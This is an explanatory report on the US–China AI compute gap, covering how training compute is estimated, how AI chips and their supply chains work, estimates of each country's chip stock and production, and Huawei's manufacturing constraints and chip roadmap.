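# Compute in US–China AI competition: will the American hardware lead last into the 2030s?

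## What is AI compute, and how is it made and counted?

Compute is the computing power available to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI), or the amount of calculation that a particular task uses. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models, and the American lead is much larger in chips than in models. American companies and their foreign suppliers produce far more AI computing power than China does, while the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it and several allies also restrict sales of the machines that make them. How long the American hardware lead can last depends on a manufacturing chain with very few companies in it, and the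 lead's importance depends on what developers do with the chips.

The models in question are mostly large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words.

### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute for training, inference and research experiments. In training, a computer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is running a trained model to answer questions or do work, and every customer request uses compute. Research experiments are harder for outsiders to see. They include testing ideas on small models before trying them on a large one, generating artificial text to train on, and training models that the company never releases.

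The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of what AI developers spend on compute for research and development (R&D), although public discussion tends to focus on it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the final run's share at 9.6% for OpenAI and, for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, 12.3% and 22.6%. For OpenAI, that was about $500 million out of $5 billion in 2024. The estimates have wide error bars, and they measure dollars rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-tuned final run does, so the final run's share of computation is probably somewhat higher.

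Inference uses compute on the same scale as R&D. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI gave R&D the larger share of its compute in 2024 and split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on press reports that put 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. A developer with enough chips for one large training run can therefore still be short of compute, which limits how many ideas it can test beforehand and how many users it can serve afterwards.

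### From a model's size to days on a cluster

Analysts count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is the number of these it performs per second. Many developers do not publish the total for a model. Anyone can estimate it, though, from two figures that they publish more often, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D):

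training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the six comes from. When a token passes forward through the model, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a change in each parameter would have altered the error. This takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, adding four operations per parameter for a total of six.

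Mixture-of-experts models, a design common among recent large models, contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database of models, applies the formula using only the parameters that are active for a given token. The formula omits the work of comparing each token with the ones before it. That work is minor when the text is short relative to the width of the model, but it grows with the length of the text, so the formula somewhat underestimates the compute used to train models on very long documents.

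DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, makes a convenient example. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives 33 trillion training tokens. So:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

(Putting in all 1.6 trillion parameters would give an answer 33 times too large.)

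To calculate how many days a training run takes from its number of operations, we need the chips' speed and an assumption about how much of that speed the run achieves. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. No large run keeps its chips at that speed, because they lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The fraction of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation rate, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. At 40%, each H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the DeepSeek run would need about 284,000 chip-days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish it in 28 days. The same run would take 38 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%.

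Those rates may be too high for Chinese developers. Denain and Wu assume a rate of only 15–35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia built for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links between chips. At 25%, training would take 45 days instead of 28.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from South Korea's SK Telecom, allows a rough check of the method. It describes a model with 33 billion active parameters and about 8.2 trillion tokens in its main training phase, which comes to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company planned for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That would require 5.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second from each chip, or about 23% of the B200's 16-bit peak of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵. This is somewhat below Epoch AI's typical range, but the actual running time may have differed from the plan. The formula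 is good enough to compare models that differ by a factor of ten, but whether a particular cluster takes one month or two depends on how well its engineers keep the chips busy.

### Inside an AI chip

"Chip" can mean one piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or the finished device that a data centre buys, which holds several dies in one package. The logic die does the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around it store the model's parameters and other data and supply them to it at high speed. The logic die and memory sit on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections, and the package encloses them all. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

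An AI chip has two separate speed limits: how fast the logic die calculates, and how fast the memory supplies it with data (the memory bandwidth). For example, the Ascend 950 from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. In Epoch AI's account of Huawei's plans, the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second and the 950DT moves 4. Huawei intends them for different stages of inference. The 950PR is for "prefill", in which the model reads the user's prompt, and the 950DT is better suited to "decode", in which the model writes its answer one token at a time.

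Some arithmetic shows why the split makes sense. Take a model with 50 billion parameters, all active and stored at one byte each, on a chip running at its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. To write a single token, the chip must read all 50 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 12.5 milliseconds on the 950DT and 31 on the 950PR. The calculation, at two operations per parameter, takes only 0.1 milliseconds. The logic dies are therefore idle nearly all the time, and faster ones would barely speed up the output.

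A chip can process all the tokens in a 10,000-token prompt together, so it reads the parameters roughly once. The calculation then takes a full second, so the time spent reading the parameters matters little, even at the slower memory's 31 milliseconds. Operators narrow the difference between processing prompts and generating answers by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. But each conversation also needs some memory of its own, which limits how many users can share a chip.

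### The supply chain, step by step

The first step in making an Nvidia chip is designing it, which takes a year or more. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that engineers design an AI chip for one process node. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, and later nodes pack transistors (the tiny switches that perform computations) more densely. The designer works within specifications that the manufacturer supplies for its node, so a company can't simply move a finished design to a different manufacturer.

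Nvidia has no factory that can make its chips, so it sends the design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, including those designed by Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away the exposed pattern. It then repeats this with new materials and masks, building up the chip in layers over hundreds of steps. A speck of dust can ruin a die. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger.

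Lithography, the printing of patterns with light, determines how small the features on a chip can be. The finest method uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, can still print quite fine features if the manufacturer exposes each layer several times, but this slows production and causes more defects.

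SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which mounts it beside the logic die and completes the package. Total production of AI chips can therefore grow only as fast as the slowest of these companies expands. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on the industry's output in late 2025.

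China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. Huawei designs most of the country's AI chips, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) fabricates them, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to produce HBM. SMIC uses only DUV machines. According to Epoch AI, its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. The supply chain is also not yet entirely Chinese. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

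| Step | United States and its partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (all American) | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu |
| Fabrication of logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (American) | CXMT, and the smaller XMC |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), EUV and DUV | No domestic EUV; SMIC relies on DUV machines, many of them from ASML |

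The "American" hardware lead is thus American mainly in design. Micron is the only US company in the other three rows of the table. The Netherlands and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States. Taiwan is a close partner without a formal defence treaty. TSMC has most of its factories there, though it is investing heavily in plants in Arizona. Export controls on manufacturing equipment also depend on the Dutch and other allied governments, because the US government does not control every important licence.

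### The H100-equivalent

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

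US export rules use a closely related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring twice as high just because it uses less precise numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 15,800. Huawei's 950DT performs roughly 1,000 trillion at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 8,000, or about half the H100's.

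These figures all measure theoretical peak arithmetic and leave out memory, so the 950PR and the 950DT count as the same amount of compute even though one moves data two and a half times as fast. Leaving out memory matters more as inference grows. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in plain 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from a new index that also includes memory and communication between chips.

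Counting in H100-equivalents also leaves out networking, which matters because large training runs need tens of thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Beyond the rack, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes per second. Two clusters with equal H100-equivalents can therefore train the same model at quite different speeds, depending on how their chips are wired together.

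Software also determines how much of the hardware a developer can use. The choice of inference software alone can change performance more than tenfold on identical chips. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's, so it expects Huawei's chips to deliver less in practice than their rating in H100-equivalents. Memory can have the opposite effect, since Huawei's 950DT counts as half an H100 by arithmetic speed but has about the same memory bandwidth, and so may be worth more than half when generating answers.

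Chip counts are estimates, because chip companies seldom disclose exact sales. In most of the ranges in Epoch AI's database, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI also aims to count chips when they are delivered, which can be some time before a data centre has the power and cabling to switch them on.

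## How much more compute does the United States have?

The United States has between 7 and 25 times as much compute as China, depending on whether one measures stock, flow or use. Stock is the computing power of all the chips a country's companies already own. Flow is the computing power of the chips that chip makers produce in a year. Use is the compute a single developer can run its work on, whoever owns the chips. The American lead is much larger in flow than in stock. The evidence on use is good for American developers but thin for Chinese ones.

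### Chips owned

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so Chinese companies owned a little over one million. Google alone owned about five million. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. Their combined share was about 14 times China's, and it excludes smaller American owners such as SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave.

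No public register of AI chips exists, so these figures come mostly from company accounts. Epoch AI uses revenue and typical prices to estimate how many chips each maker sold, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from a handful of very large customers, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI adjusts those estimates where they conflict with other evidence. For example, the analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget during an AI building boom. That seems unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

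The Chinese figure needs less guesswork of this kind. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to comply with US export rules, as AMD did the MI308X, so nearly all of those chips went to Chinese buyers. Epoch AI adds Nvidia's earlier sales to China and all of Huawei's Ascend chips. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia, at least on paper, as the largest source of AI computing power in China.

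The 5% figure omits smuggled chips and any computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also omits chips designed by Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, because the dataset covers only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Those chips are already in the world total because their makers sold them to someone. Counting them as Chinese would therefore leave the total unchanged and raise China's share to between about 7% and 13%, with the median estimate giving 8% or 9%.

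### Why other estimates give China 10% or more

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second set of national shares, based on customs records. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most pass through customs on the way to a data centre.

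Customs records show where chips went rather than who owns them. A data centre that Microsoft owns in Europe counts towards the American share in the ownership estimate and towards Europe's in the customs estimate. The customs estimate also runs into 2026, and it may include some smuggled chips if they appear in the trade data. Together with the smuggling adjustment, these differences explain most of the gap between the 5% and 10% estimates.

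The US share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to customs data cited in a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), so the gap was still widening. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same data, but 10% by computing power, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

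Surveys of individual computing clusters give similar shares, but they are weaker evidence because they include only the clusters that researchers can find. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* adds up 482 clusters from an Epoch AI dataset and finds 77.6% of the computing power in the United States and 10.8% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose data Epoch AI took over, covers an estimated 10–20% of the world total but judges the overall distribution broadly representative. Chinese clusters are especially hard to find. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. But most American compute is missing from the surveys too, and nobody knows which country is undercounted more.

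The customs estimate puts the American lead in the stock of compute at about seven to one. It is probably the best single estimate, because it is the newest and does not depend on what owners choose to disclose.

### Chips made each year

National shares of the world's compute follow shares of recent production within a few years, because production is growing so fast. The world total roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute in existence at the end of that year was less than a year old. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

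Most comparisons of production set Huawei against Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, and the two advantages multiply:

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
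| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much compute as Huawei. Huawei would still produce less than a sixth of Nvidia's compute if it made as many chips as Nvidia, and a quarter if it made the same number as now but each was as powerful as Nvidia's.

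Epoch AI estimates the number of Huawei chips from how much memory the company can obtain, and its estimate agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. The uncertainty is considerable, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes a much larger gap, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. But Epoch AI's figures imply that a hundredfold increase from 2026 would give Huawei almost four times Nvidia's current output, so the Council must be starting from a far lower number for Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate is safer to use because Epoch AI has published the calculation behind it.

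### Is Huawei against Nvidia a fair comparison?

Both countries have AI chip designers other than Huawei and Nvidia. But Huawei accounts for most of China's output, so including the other Chinese designers could at most double the total, to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

The American total leaves out at least as much. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that those chips amount to two million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Huawei will produce in the whole year. Broadcom shipped about half as much the previous quarter. Chips from Amazon and AMD add more to the American total.

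Not all of Nvidia's chips go to American companies, however. Projects that foreign governments support in their national interest, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI," made up around 15% of the company's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Private companies abroad also buy Nvidia chips.

A cautious estimate that includes all three corrections doubles Huawei's output to represent all of China, takes 15% off Nvidia's, and adds only the two quarters of TPU shipments. This gives the United States about 22.5 million H100-equivalents to China's 1.8 million, a ratio of about 13 to one. A full count of American chips would raise the ratio, and a full count of Nvidia's foreign customers would lower it.

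That is still nearly twice the seven-to-one ratio in the stock, mainly because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. They bought Nvidia chips in large numbers when the rules allowed it, and smugglers have brought in more. How long the stock stays more evenly divided than production depends partly on how many foreign chips China can keep obtaining. Nvidia's 2026 output alone is larger than the entire world stock at the end of 2025, while Huawei's would not quite double the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned then.

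### What a single developer can run on

A country's total compute is a poor guide to how much any one developer has. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it uses about half of that for its cloud business and some of the rest to select advertisements and recommend videos.

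Epoch AI has estimated what five American developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
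| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this capacity into a number of chips using the power needs of Nvidia's servers, then checked the result against reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year.

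OpenAI was using between 10% and 15% of the compute then in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The range is wide because chips take time to install, and probably between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. OpenAI alone was using more compute than all Chinese companies together owned if smuggled chips are excluded, and about as much if the median estimate of smuggled chips is included.

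There is no matching table for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's ownership data treat China as a single customer, so they do not show how DeepSeek compares with Alibaba. What is public consists mostly of reports about particular sites:

- DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, an article on a small news site. At half an H100 each, they would come to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of what OpenAI had in 2025. They would also take half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.
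- Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of this as an open question.
- Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

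Only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres built or under construction in July 2026 are in China, according to Epoch AI data reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Sites of this size matter most for very large training runs, and US companies also lead among the known runs. Our World in Data lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the largest, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained all of the top seven. By the formula in the previous section, the main training phase of DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about one-hundredth as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate, so a large Chinese run could be missing from the list.

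### Capital spending

American companies have more compute largely because they spend far more on it. In 2025 Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, and Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Together, these four spent just over $300 billion. Amazon spent more than any of them, but a large part of that went on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. None of the five reports AI spending separately, so the totals include some ordinary computing and buildings. The five companies' combined spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expected AI investment worldwide to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

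AI developers' own spending on compute is also rising. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of this is rent paid to the same cloud companies, so adding it to their capital spending would count many chips twice.

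For China, Hart reports planned investment of $532 billion over five years to support a government target of 9,800 exaFLOPS (9.8 × 10²¹ operations per second) by 2030. The investment averages about $106 billion a year, slightly less than Microsoft alone spent in 2025, and it is only planned, whereas the American figures are money already spent. If the target refers to 16-bit operations, it equals the computing power of about ten million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026.

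Nvidia's B300 also delivers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend costs about $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, and the B300 performs nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations per second. The two are level on memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's disadvantage is smaller for a Chinese company that buys chips mainly to generate answers.

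## How good are the AI chips and clusters China makes itself?

Huawei's AI chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, and Somala and Bye expect them to stay roughly that far behind until 2030. The main cause is manufacturing. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and it wastes more of the silicon it processes. Huawei is trying to compensate with larger packages, stacked logic dies and very large systems of linked chips. But Nvidia is also enlarging its packages and plans to stack logic dies two years before Huawei does so in an AI chip.

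### Printing fine features with DUV light

The wavelength of its light limits how close together a lithography machine can print two lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC's best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and sharpen the image by passing it through a film of very pure water, which is why engineers call them immersion machines. Even so, they cannot print lines much closer than 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure, and the densest parts of a 7 nm-class chip need lines 30 to 40 nanometres apart. (The name of a process node no longer matches any measurement on the chip.)

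SMIC gets past this limit with multipatterning, which builds up one dense pattern in several rounds. In the simplest version, the machine prints every other line, the factory etches those lines into the wafer, and the machine then prints the missing lines in the gaps. Another version needs only one exposure for the lines themselves. The factory deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and removes the original line, leaving two narrower ones. Doing this twice turns each line into four, so lines printed 80 nanometres apart end up 20 nanometres apart. Huawei has filed patents on this technique, called quadruple patterning, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

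Each round of patterning adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps. Extra exposures also take up time on the lithography machines, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers. The patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres, and each additional step can introduce a defect. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). But SMIC cannot solve the throughput problem just by buying more, because the Dutch government controls further sales of the immersion machines it needs.

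With these methods, SMIC reaches about half of TSMC's transistor density. SMIC's best process in mass production, which it calls N+3, is in the 5–7 nm class, and TSMC began producing 7 nm chips in 2018. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser. TSMC plans to be producing 1.6 nm-class chips by 2028, so its chips should remain roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

### Yields on large dies

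A designer with less dense transistors can use more silicon instead, but yield falls quickly as dies grow. If defects land on the wafer at random and any one of them ruins a die, the share of dies that work is:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example based on Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres. Suppose that 70% of these dies work. Then D is −ln(0.7) ÷ 137, or about 0.0026, which is one defect for every 384 square millimetres. On an 800-square-millimetre die, the size that Nvidia uses, the same defect density gives:

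Y = exp(−0.0026 × 800) ≈ 12%

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 dies of that size, so about eight of them would work. The same wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, of which about 35%, or 50, would work. Putting two in each package would give 25 chips, each with as much silicon as one large die. Using smaller dies triples the output, but the two dies in each package have to be connected.

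The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC does not publish its yields. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that SMIC's yields at 7 nm were below 50%, while TSMC's were 90%. If both figures refer to dies of the same size, SMIC had more than six times as many defects per square millimetre. SMIC may have improved since then. The formula also underestimates the share of usable chips, because designers include spare processing cores and switch off the faulty ones.

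### The Ascend 950 against the H100 and B300

Huawei has already switched to smaller dies. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. TSMC reportedly made many of the dies used in these chips. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies measure about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change.

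The new 950 is a step down from the 910C by the usual count, which compares a chip's speed on 16-bit numbers with an H100's. The 910C performs about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.76 of an H100, while the 950 counts as only half of one. But this count leaves out the 950's ability to calculate directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers (a compact format for numbers with a fractional part), which the 910C lacks and which speeds up models that use the format. It also leaves out memory bandwidth, which is 4 terabytes per second on the 950DT, compared with 3.2 on the 910C and 3.3 on the H100.

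Nvidia's B300 has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth and 6.75 times its peak speed on 4-bit numbers. About a factor of two in speed comes from the B300's larger chip area, as it has two logic dies close to the maximum size. Denser transistors, more efficient arithmetic circuits, a higher clock speed and a larger power supply account for the remaining factor of three or so.

### Huawei's roadmap to the Ascend 970

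Huawei published a three-year plan for its chips in September 2025, and a year later it moved some of the launch dates earlier. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the original specifications. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the new dates for the Ascend 960, which Huawei has split into DT and PR versions, as it did with the 950. The table compares the planned chips with Nvidia's, with speeds in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of 4-bit operations per second.

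| Chip | Launch | Peak 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8 in the 2025 plan | 14.4 |

Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that Huawei's 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, will have twice the 4-bit speed that observers expected, which implies about 8 quadrillion operations per second. Somala and Bye put Huawei's revised target at a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold in the 2025 plan. If they are measuring 4-bit speed from the 950 onwards, the 970 would reach about 14 quadrillion operations per second, matching Nvidia's B300 about three years after the B300 launched.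 Under the 2025 plan, the 970 would only have come close to the B200, which dates from late 2024.

The faster schedule makes some earlier comparisons out of date. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's advantage per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, based on Rubin's speed divided by the 950's. If the 960DT arrives on time, the ratio will be about nine early that year, and the 960PR would bring it down to between four and five for work that suits 4-bit numbers. But part of the improvement comes from redesigning the circuits for 4-bit numbers, so it will help less with training, which mostly uses 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

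Better transistors can supply very little of the planned growth. The 960 will use the same SMIC process as the 950. The 970 will probably use the next one, but even for the original fourfold target, a 20% gain in density leaves a factor of 3.3 to come from elsewhere. Apart from changes in precision, most of that has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A large package is harder to assemble, and when one fails, the manufacturer loses all the good dies and memory inside it. Meanwhile, TSMC is enlarging its packages for Nvidia, from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

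Huawei has kept to its launch dates fairly reliably so far. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned, and systems built from the 950 were in commercial use by September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). But Huawei acknowledged at an event that month that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). For now, high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than logic dies do.

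### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to raise the density of its AI chips from about 2030 by stacking one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers fit up to twice as many into each square millimetre of chip area. Stacking also shortens some wires, because a signal that would otherwise cross the die can travel a short distance vertically instead. A chip's slowest signal path limits its clock speed, so shorter paths may allow it to run faster.

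The two layers need very dense connections to work as one processor. HBM makers usually join their layers with solder bumps, which are too large and too widely spaced for this. LogicFolding instead uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on one die directly to copper pads on the other. China is reasonably well placed to do this, because the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory and most of the necessary machines are outside the export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

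Huawei is trying the technique on phones first. Its Kirin 2026 chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, up from 155 million in the previous model, and uses 41% less power for the same performance, according to company figures in TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Only the most critical parts of the chip have two layers.

Nearly all of the power saving comes from running the new chip more slowly and at a lower voltage. Epoch AI notes that Huawei measured the new chip at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts and the old one at 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage, so these settings alone would cut it by about 39%. If Huawei's measurements are right, folding lets the chip run at these lower settings without losing performance. Huawei also reports a 13% higher top clock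 speed, but it measured that at the full 1.1 volts, so the chip can't achieve both gains at once.

An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds, and heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Yield is also a problem, because both dies in a stack must work. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of the phone dies work, so about half of two-die stacks have two good dies. With 800-square-millimetre dies and a yield of 12%, fewer than 2% of stacks would. Testing the dies and stacking only good ones would avoid most of this loss, but LogicFolding appears to depend mainly on bonding whole wafers, so the good dies can't be picked out first.

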